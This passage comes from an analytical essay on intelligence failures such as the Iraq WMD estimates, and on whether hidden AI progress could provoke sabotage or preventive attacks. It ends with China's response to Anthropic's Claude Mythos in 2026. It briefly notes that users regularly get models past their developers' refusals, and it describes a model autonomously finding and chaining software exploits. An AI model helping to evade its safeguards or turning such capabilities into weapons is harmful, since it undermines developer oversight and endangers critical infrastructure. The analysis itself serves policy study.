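| Missiles | Some exceeded the 150 km limit set by the UN | None | Correct |

The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth about the nuclear programme. It pointed out that Iraq was buying tubes in very large quantities and making little effort to hide it, which was unusual for a secret bomb project. It also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", and the most important of these reports relied on forged documents.

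The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases, the reassembly of Iraq's nuclear scientists, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, though no other agency gave those reports much weight. Most agencies therefore accepted the conclusion without agreeing on the evidence for it, and they should have been more concerned about that.

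The claim about mobile biological factories came almost entirely from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. Serious doubts about him arose inside the agencies after they published the estimate. Nobody passed these on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove weak evidence from his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. The commission also found that repetition in daily reports to the president could make one source seem like several.

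A week before Congress voted on the use of force, the CIA published an unclassified version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared it with the parts of the secret original that the government later released and found "striking differences". The published text dropped many of the qualifying phrases and did not name the agencies that disagreed. Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room, but *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary.

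### Why Saddam kept the world guessing

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, studied captured papers and questioned Iraq's former leaders. The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) concludes that Iraq's capability was essentially destroyed in 1991. Saddam Hussein wanted above all to end the UN sanctions. He meant to rebuild some of his weapons afterwards, but left no written plan.

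Saddam's main reason for not proving that he had no weapons of mass destruction was Iran, which all the senior officials the group interviewed regarded as Iraq's principal enemy in the region. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground attacks in the 1980s, and that fear of his weapons had kept American forces from going further in 1991. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, told the Senate that Saddam had been deliberately ambiguous mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons.

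Saddam could not show the Americans that he did not have the suspected weapons without also showing the Iranians. In the model, a state that has not armed would willingly let its rival inspect it, but a real government may refuse because it wants to keep another enemy uncertain, or because inspectors might expose secrets about its own security.

This account relies heavily on statements from prisoners who feared prosecution and had reasons to shift blame, though investigators checked them against documents where they could. Saddam also gave up much of the ambiguity before the war by letting inspectors back in. Duelfer had expected to find more weapons, but according to PBS (2004), he came to see the inspectors' return as a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stocks.

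Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. The rockets were inaccurate, and the minister in charge demanded quick results. His engineers were afraid of him and had no time to find the cause, so they tightened the tubes' specifications to look busy and hoped for the best. The CIA took the unusually strict specifications as evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. An analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed the real reason for them.

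### Mistaken analysts or determined leaders?

Jervis studied the Iraq intelligence failure in a 2006 article and in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He thought the official inquiries assumed too easily that a wrong answer must have come from bad methods. Given Saddam's behaviour, it was more plausible that he was hiding weapons than that he was risking his rule to protect nothing. Jervis's main criticism was that analysts did not realise how much their conclusions rested on this plausibility rather than on individual reports. They interpreted each new report in light of what they already believed, then counted it as further support. They also rarely asked what evidence they should expect to see if Iraq had large programmes.

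Jervis thought better analysis would have made the estimates less certain without reversing them. The commission was harsher and thought the agencies should have come much closer to the truth. Its case is stronger on the nuclear programme, since the State Department's analysts saw the same evidence and did come closer. Jervis is more convincing on chemical and biological weapons, because no American agency dissented and intelligence services in countries that opposed the war mostly also believed Iraq had them.

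Another objection is that none of this mattered much because the leaders had already made up their minds. Paul Pillar, who was the senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that intelligence had played remarkably little part in the decision. In July 2002, more than two months before the estimate, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington and told his prime minister that officials there now saw war as inevitable. According to the minutes, he also said that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Paul Wolfowitz, once an adviser to Team B and by then deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on Iraq's weapons as the main public reason for war because it was the one reason everyone could agree on.

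The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used those judgements, and analysts may adjust their judgements to suit their readers without anyone pressing them. Jervis doubted that pressure explained the basic error, since most of the beliefs dated from before Bush took office, but he conceded that pressure might have made analysts sound more certain.

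The dates make it very unlikely that the October estimate caused the decision to invade. A belief that analysts had held for years more plausibly contributed. Without it, the administration would have had a much harder time persuading Congress or recruiting Britain, and some officials probably did fear that Saddam would give weapons to terrorists. Debs and Monteiro use the invasion to illustrate their theory, and it fits in one respect, because the United States attacked on a mistaken suspicion.

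It fits less well in another. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, so by early 2003 Iraq was becoming easier to see. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Suppose someone started from a 25% belief in such a programme and gave the inspectors an 80% chance of finding it. After they found nothing, that belief should have fallen to about 6%. With stopping a real programme worth 0.6, attacking would then have paid only if the war cost less than 0.04. (Chemical and biological stocks would have been easier to hide, so the inspections counted for less there.)

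American leaders could still want war if they distrusted the inspectors, expected the war to be very easy or had other reasons for it. In a television interview on 16 March, Vice President Dick Cheney said that the head of the atomic agency was wrong and that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. The inspectors left Iraq two days later, and the invasion began on 20 March.

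## The debate over whether hidden AI progress would provoke an attack

Strategists who argue about attacks on AI programmes disagree about whether the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate all the others for good. If it could, a rival might run enormous risks to stop it, but few risks would be worth running if the winner would get only a richer economy and better drones. When the United States invaded Iraq, by contrast, everyone agreed that the kinds of weapons at issue could exist.

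### What the leader might gain

The fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026) define in *Demonstrating Restraint* as a lead that covers every kind of power and lasts indefinitely. A country that had the world's best hackers for eighteen months would therefore not qualify. Patell and Guest doubt that any country could gain such an advantage, because it would first have to ensure that nuclear retaliation could no longer do it unacceptable harm.

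Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country leading in AI could win militarily without "godlike advances". In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected automated research and factories to push economic growth into the tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, an economy grows almost fourteenfold in a decade, while at 3% it grows by about a third. The leader could then build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

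James Fearon's paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues makes a good case that states have no reason to panic about coming second in AI. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its economy and army. Nuclear-armed North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a poorer country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer one. Even a near-perfect missile shield would not change this, because the weaker side could smuggle bombs into the leading state's territory or hide them on the seabed.

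Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Fearon dismisses superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly everything) partly because nobody can say what it would be like. They note that viruses were also hard to imagine before modern medicine. That is a fair point, but a government can't plan around powers it can't describe, and Fearon admits that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument.

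A more practical weakness of Fearon's argument is that it mostly concerns conquest. He accepts that if only one side could disable its enemy's military networks, this could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. A country could lose a lot in a conventional attack even if it kept its nuclear deterrent.

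*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a conventional war easily, because armies adapt to each other so quickly. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to rush or to keep their AI progress secret.

### The threat of mutual sabotage

The best-known prediction of attacks comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who were respectively an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to answer any aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the current situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If they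 are right, the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, since nobody would make a bid that was bound to fail.

Nuclear deterrence has an advantage over deterrence in AI because a nuclear attack is obvious and retaliation comes afterwards. Sabotage has to come before a bid for AI dominance succeeds, so a rival must detect the bid while it is under way and distinguish it from a company training its next product, which uses the same buildings and staff. For the threat to deter, countries that hold back must also expect to be spared, because a government that expects sabotage whatever it does has little to lose by making the bid.

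An invented example shows how poor visibility affects such a threat. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any three-month period that a rival is making a dangerous bid. Over 1,000 such periods, there would be 20 bids and 980 periods without one.

| Quality of intelligence | Chance of an alarm during a bid | Chance of an alarm otherwise | Bids caught | False alarms | Bids missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
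| Poor, with a low bar for raising the alarm | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 10 |
| Poor, with a high bar | 20% | 1% | 4 | About 10 | 16 |
| Good | 95% | 0.1% | 19 | About 1 | 1 |

If a government had poor intelligence and attacked at every alarm, with a low threshold for raising one, five out of six of its attacks would hit a harmless programme, and it would still miss half the bids. A higher threshold would reduce mistaken attacks but miss most of the bids, and only better information would reduce both errors.

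The RAND paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also block the attack. In that case, the threat of attack might encourage a government to hide its work and speed it up, which the threat is meant to discourage.

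The argument about hundreds of targets is weaker when the sabotage is subtle. Corrupting one important training run might gain the saboteur months without destroying anything, and the victim might blame its own engineers. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter such sabotage. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), Karl Mueller compares the losing side to a chess player who would happily trade a rook for the opponent's queen.

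RAND has also studied sabotage with game theory. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage.

Suppose, as an illustration, that both countries get a payoff of 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if they sabotage each other. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each country then does better by committing sabotage, whether it expects to be left alone (4 rather than 3) or sabotaged (1 rather than 0).

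Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate. In the example, a saboteur gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round if the victim retaliates forever. If each round counts half as much as the one before, those later losses add up to 2, which is more than the gain of 1.

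But suppose there is also a 70% chance before each new round that somebody makes a decisive breakthrough and the game ends. The later losses then shrink to about 0.35, and sabotage pays again. Fear of a decisive advantage can destroy cooperation in this way even if the advantage never arrives. (That is one possible reason for Root's result, and his own equations may work differently.)

Root's last version includes dangers that grow for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These could make cooperation worthwhile if both governments believe the dangers are real.

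### Would faster and more visible progress be safer?

If poor visibility is the problem, one answer is to make AI progress more visible. Kreps goes further, arguing that faster progress could also be safer because a shorter period of uncertainty before AGI would give governments fewer chances to misjudge each other.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate crises and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or a troop movement. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences. She favors separate national and commercial systems that share some rules for testing and reporting over a United Nations AI, which she considers implausible.

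Kreps's proposal depends on governments and leading companies being able to observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of ability, even if the designs stay secret. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and watching energy use. But she also admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may end up worse off. Her proposal therefore assumes away much of the secrecy that creates the problem.

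Energy use, one of the signs she lists, can show that a company is running a very large number of chips, but not whether it has found a way to get twice as much from them. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, points out that a country may also run data centres abroad, and that outsiders find it hard to verify what any given chip is doing.

Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed. He argues that companies and countries cut corners on safety and security when they race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in published policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2025 outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

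This last piece of evidence also partly supports Kreps. A company that releases its models sooner hides them for less time, so competition may be making the frontier easier to see even as it makes the models less safe. The added visibility doesn't help much if the most important models never go on sale.

Brundage's stronger argument is that governments would have little time to adapt. The Cold War rivals spent years developing hotlines, doctrines and military contacts that made nuclear weapons somewhat less dangerous. With AI, he thinks the balance of power could change within weeks or months, and a government that believed its rival was about to pass a point of no return might strike on incomplete information. Kreps is right that a long period of ambiguity offers many chances for mistakes, but it also gives governments time to correct them. A fast race might produce fewer crises but give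 governments less time to think during each one.

The disagreement is partly about dates. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so her ambiguous period could last for decades. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in 2026 makes a wait of decades look less likely, but governments could be just as confused if the ambiguous period lasted only two years.

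Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe worry less about ambiguity. They expect companies to publicise breakthroughs for commercial reasons and the major powers to reach milestones at about the same time. They also think that a country unsure how large its lead is, or how long it will last, has less reason to try anything dramatic. This last point is a useful reminder that uncertainty doesn't always tempt people to act, but it applies mainly to the country in front. The country behind may be worrying about the same uncertain lead.

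Information can be harmful even when nobody is considering an attack. Rendall and colleagues cite an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, first circulated in 2013 as *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, but care slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its level of care.

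A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a competitor wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1, a competitor's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of g. If the leader chooses care s, the other team can win only by cutting its own care to just below s − g. It prefers to do so if s − g is greater than s × (1 − e), or equivalently if s is greater than g/e. So the most care the leader can take without being undercut is g/e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity (e) of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's care is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With the same enmity and a gap of 0.8, the chance is 20%.

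For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives the following average chances of disaster at three levels of knowledge.

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has less reason to gamble. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. But in the second column, if teams already know their own strength, showing them the competitor's can lower the average risk, because some discover that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

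This model does not include attacks, so its results do not apply directly to sabotage. They do suggest a problem with making AI progress visible. If inspectors revealed that two countries had almost equally advanced AI, they might calm fears of a secret lead but also give both countries a reason to skip safety tests.

### The beliefs that would make an attack likelier

Most of this argument is about what governments might believe. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) gives a more systematic account of which beliefs matter. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables in its framework. The last column of the table below adds a guess about how secrecy might affect each.

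| Variable | What makes an attack more tempting | What secrecy might do |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect it to be large, fast and lasting | Leaves leaders free to imagine a large shift or none, and makes a real one seem sudden |
| How well an attack would work | Force could stop the rival's rise | Makes the right target harder to find |
| What an attack would cost | The attacker expects little retaliation | Has little effect on open strikes, but secret sabotage may look cheap |
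| Whether conflict looks inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to turn on them sooner or later | Looks like evidence of hostile plans |

A second version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to develop it will keep its lead. A leader who expects a rival's lead to last only a year can wait for it to end instead of attacking.

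A country may be terrified of a rival's progress and still not attack, because it can't find the laboratory or because the rival has nuclear weapons. Secrecy can therefore raise or lower the risk of an attack, since it may frighten a government while making an attack less likely to succeed. Khrushchev's claims about missiles he didn't have produced both effects before satellites could check them.

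In a rough version of the calculation, a government takes the chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage and use it, then multiplies that chance by the share of the danger an attack would remove. Attacking is worthwhile if the result is greater than the harm from the attack, on a scale where the harm from being dominated is 1. If sabotage would remove half the danger and do 0.05 of harm, including the risk of escalation, it is worthwhile when the government thinks the chance of domination is above 10%. If open war would also remove half the danger but do 0.5 of harm, it would not be worthwhile even at 99%.

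Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Most writing about hidden models describes the opposite case, in which a country that has fallen behind attacks the leader out of fear.

There are good reasons to take this finding seriously. A country that has built AGI knows that it is possible and roughly what it can do, while the country behind can only guess. The leader may also have better tools for an attack and face a less capable target. If this is right, more of the danger comes from a government that knows its own hidden model is very good and wonders how soon a rival will have one like it. Showing the rival that model would do little to remove the government's temptation to attack.

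Mueller adds that AI competition would cause a war only if it made leaders want to use force and deterrence then failed. Deterrence usually works between great powers because they can see that a major war would be terrible. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, such as cyber sabotage or the assassination of researchers, which can seem low-risk but still escalate.

China might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies take the expensive first steps, steal or copy what works, and try to put it to better use. Attacking an American data centre would then destroy something they hoped to learn from. China's leaders might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private laboratory.

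### Disbelief as a brake

Rendall and colleagues see reason for some optimism in the fact that a preventive attack requires leaders to believe in something that hasn't happened yet. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

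Some argue that doubt about a rival's AI progress discourages an attack, but that this restraint could fail if the progress became undeniable. A country might then risk nuclear war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, much as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly going through an "intelligence explosion", meaning very fast recursive self-improvement.

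Greater visibility could therefore make an attack more likely. Suppose that, before any dramatic evidence appears, a leader sees a 2% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the rival would get that advantage first, and a 50% chance that the rival would then use it against his country. The combined chance is 0.5%, far below the 10% at which sabotage becomes worthwhile in the example above. If a demonstration persuades him to raise the first figure to 90%, the combined chance rises to about 22%, and sabotage now looks worthwhile even though he has learned nothing new about the rival's intentions.

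American estimates of Soviet weapons rose suddenly after the Soviet hydrogen bomb test of 1953 and again after Sputnik. A government that had ignored a rival's hidden AI models for years might react just as badly to learning that it had been wrong.

Import AI says the RAND research raises the awkward question of whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI could become, or mostly to avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Mueller advises whoever leads the race to avoid overselling AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. He adds that the US government has little control over such claims, because AI companies make grand predictions to attract investment.

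Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor safety policy. Rendall and colleagues point out that the same complacency leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. It might also stop them from protecting their own laboratories, and would leave them unprepared when the evidence became hard to ignore. Mueller's advice is easier to defend, since a country can describe AI's abilities accurately without promising that it will rule the world.

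Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel forced to race to superintelligence if the exaggerated story that it is already racing becomes widely accepted. They do not think China is obviously racing, at least in public, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of that story.

### Reassuring a rival that is unsure

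A government that wanted to lower the risk of attack could try to persuade its rival that it would not misuse a lead in AI. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would show that it would not use overwhelming power from AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling." They argue that restraint should be considered alongside other strategies, but don't claim it is the best one. Reassuring China would also benefit the United States, because a war between them would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

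In the hardest case, China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and China has to trust the United States completely. Patell and Guest point out that a real rival would probably have doubts. It may be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether the United States would use it to dominate other countries. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary.

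This makes reassurance easier than it sounds. Suppose a rival gives each of the first three points a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The combined chance of being trampled is 12.5%, a little above the 10% at which sabotage became worthwhile in the earlier example. American promises only have to lower the third figure from 50% to below 40%. If the rival were certain about the first two points, they would have to lower it to below 10%.

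The United States would have a strong interest in making such promises whether or not it meant them, so there is reason to be wary of them. Patell and Guest examine several ways to make a promise believable by attaching burdens that an insincere state would be unwilling to accept, but most of them work badly in this case.

A country could try to prove its good faith by spending money now. Suppose a peaceful country gains 1 by avoiding an attack, while an aggressive country gains 5 because it also gets to dominate everyone later. The aggressive country would then spend any amount that the peaceful one would, so a rival can't tell from the spending which kind of country it faces.

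A government can also stake its reputation by making the promise in public, since voters or other countries usually punish broken promises. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a defeated adversary, and a country with a decisive advantage could ignore foreign opinion.

A better method is for a country to hand over something valuable that it gets back only if it keeps its word. The United States, for example, could place assets in escrow and lose them if it used AI to attack another country's sovereignty. This gives even a selfish government a reason to comply, but the deposit may be too small. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the government might be willing to lose a sum that looked enormous on the day of the agreement in order to dominate the world.

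Intentions can also change after the promise. A new president may want different things, or the same president may find that nearly unlimited power is more tempting than expected. Regular diplomacy can help a little by giving the other side fresh evidence, but a government can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many partial measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

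The strongest promise would make trampling impossible, for instance because the AI systems themselves reliably refused to help with it. No developer can yet guarantee such refusals. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and an AI system that refused to design a weapon might still make a scientific discovery that someone else used to build one.

A rival would also have to verify that the powerful models it had seen could not or would not help to overpower it, and that there were no others it had not seen. To rule out a secret data centre running hidden models, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

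The same uncertainty therefore makes a rival easier to reassure if it doubts that a decisive advantage exists, but harder to reassure if it suspects that some models are hidden from it. Private ownership of AI doesn't solve this problem, because a rival may still associate a company's AI with its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from what is now Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

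Some defensive measures can reduce the risk of an attack even when rivals do not trust each other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter new military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A nervous rival has less reason to attack a few data centres if doing so would achieve little. The United States would also have less reason to attack on suspicion if it could withstand a surprise from a rival.

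Protecting the AI industry from attack has limits. Mueller noted that a country can't fully protect its industry and also leave it vulnerable to reassure rivals, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed. Extra sites and stricter security cost money, and private companies may refuse to pay for them. A rival that believes it is about to lose for good might also attack a laboratory before its protection is finished.

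## China's response to Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave several dozen organisations access to the model but refused access to China. This is the closest real case so far of a state facing a rival's model that it cannot test.

China's response to Claude Mythos is only partial evidence of how states plan for rival AI they cannot see, because Mythos was not a secret. Anthropic let only chosen customers use the model, but its existence was public, so China was reacting to a model it had read about. China might have been more alarmed by a model it only suspected existed, or not alarmed at all.

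### What Anthropic announced

Mythos was fully hidden for only a short time, and the known Chinese reactions all came after that. In late March, *Fortune* obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post describing the model as "far ahead" of every other model in cyber capabilities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also privately warning senior American officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.

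Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had taken a few weeks to find thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this work without human guidance.

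Eleven partners got access to Claude Mythos first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. No Chinese company was among the named partners, and Anthropic did not plan a general release. In the same public announcement, Anthropic listed China among the countries whose hackers threatened other states' infrastructure, and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Chinese officials could find plenty to worry about in the announcement alone.

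Outsiders could check some of these claims at once, because the developers had already fixed the three flaws described above. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that does not reveal the text but that in practice only the same text will produce. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the details, and anyone can confirm that it had them in April. So that spring a foreign analyst could verify that the model had found some serious old flaws, but had to wait to learn about the rest. None of this showed how the model would perform against a well-defended power grid.

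At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and they refused. telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* summarises the *New York Times* report, in which American officials said Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The request alarmed staff at the White House National Security Council, perhaps rightly, but it is weak evidence of a plan to attack, since a country that wanted to repair its own banks' software would have asked for the same thing. Anthropic had no way to give China access for repairs without also making the model available for attacks.

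On 12 June the American government tightened access further by ordering Anthropic to suspend a later version, Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Two weeks later it restored access for more than 100 American organisations, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026). One reason for the order was reportedly that the White House suspected a group linked to China had already used Mythos (O'Brien, *China may have accessed Mythos*, 2026, citing Semafor). If the suspicion was correct, somebody in China knew more about the model than Beijing's later complaints imply.

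### A security company asks for a Chinese Mythos

On 24 June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology, told a conference in Beijing that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon". *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) is about his speech. Zhou thought the model had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and enabled almost anyone to carry out cyberattacks. American organisations could use it to search Chinese systems for weaknesses, while China was not allowed even to see it. He wanted China to build its own equivalent, so that each side would deter the other as nuclear powers do.

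Zhou's company, 360, unveiled two models in late June as counterparts to Mythos, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). Like the American Air Force officers who wanted more bombers, Zhou may have believed what he was saying, but his company would gain if the government believed it too.

Anthropic's announcement does not include his hundredfold figure. It did say that the company expected partners to use Mythos to test finished programs without seeing their source code, and that skill would work just as well on Chinese programs. His nuclear comparison is partly right. A country that reveals a software flaw to prove its strength usually loses the use of that flaw, because the other side repairs it. But it can show that it has a model capable of finding more, which is roughly what Anthropic did in April.

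Zhou's complaint about being left out is his strongest point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the organisations using Mythos find 20 serious flaws a day in widely used software, and repairs take 60 days on average. At any moment, the programme's participants would collectively know of about 1,200 flaws (20 × 60) still open on computers everywhere, including in China. If repairs took 30 days, the number would fall to 600.

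The programme also protects Chinese users of Linux or a common web browser, after a delay, because they get the same repairs as everyone else. It does much less for software that only China uses. Partners have little reason to look for flaws in that software to report them, and an American agency that looked for other reasons could keep its findings secret.

In July the Chinese government was reportedly considering secrecy of its own. Zafar, citing Reuters, writes that officials held meetings with Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, about how to restrict access to the country's most advanced models. The officials also considered using the national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology.

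Until then, Chinese laboratories had been known for publishing their models for anyone to download. If the best ones are no longer published, American analysts will also have to guess what their rival's models can do. This is the security dilemma applied to secrecy, since each government hides its models partly because the other does.

### What Beijing feared and what it planned

The best evidence of private official opinion is an early August Bloomberg report that cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to a summary in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器*, Chinese officials thought that others might use models like Mythos as offensive weapons, possibly against China, and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes.

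Chinese officials had no plans for immediate action against Anthropic or any other American developer. They were preparing a response in case Washington acted first against Chinese AI companies. That response might include sanctions or putting American AI companies on a list of restricted entities. They wanted a fairly friendly atmosphere before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September.

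The anonymous officials may have been bargaining, since they spoke to a foreign news agency seven weeks before a summit. They could help China argue for access by sounding worried, or protect the visit by sounding calm. But the news agency's report matches what the officials did next.

On 30 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV set out terms for the AI talks due before the summit. The United States would first have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The post also accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. The demand was sensible, since disclosure and audits would have given China some of the information it lacked about American models. The talks went ahead three weeks later.

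### The minister's article

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence and secret police agency. On 13 September he published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of China's internet regulator. The article is the closest thing to a public Chinese intelligence estimate of Mythos.

Chen listed six dangers from AI. The first was to political security, where he warned that hostile forces could use AI to invent rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply. The second was a "disruptive upgrade" of cyber attack and defence, and he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) translates him as saying that the two models mark the point at which AI makes finding flaws and writing malware markedly more efficient and easier to turn into weapons. Chen added that some countries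 and organisations could now find flaws in bulk and carry out complicated attacks automatically, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

China's spy chief named two US models, both already public knowledge. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he gave no example of an attack. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that he also did not mention China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

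Much of the article was about China. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), an English-language account in the state newspaper China Daily, led with Chen's call for a domestic system to prevent and control AI risks. The next day, China's internet regulator released a new version of its guidance on governing AI, which treats losing control of AI systems as a core risk. A stricter system would probably give Chen's ministry more authority, so he had a reason to stress the danger at home whatever he thought of the Americans.

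### Was the fear larger than the evidence?

| Who | Main claim | Published support | What the evidence did not show | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, June | Mythos is like a nuclear weapon and China needs its own | Thousands of new flaws, some in every major system | A hundredfold speed-up, or damage on a nuclear scale | His company sells security products |
| Unnamed officials, August | Others could use Mythos to attack China | Anthropic was discussing its offensive abilities with the US government | Any plan to use it that way | Bargaining before a summit |
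| Chen, September | Such models put critical infrastructure at serious risk | The same, plus similar Western warnings | Any attack on China | More powers for his ministry |

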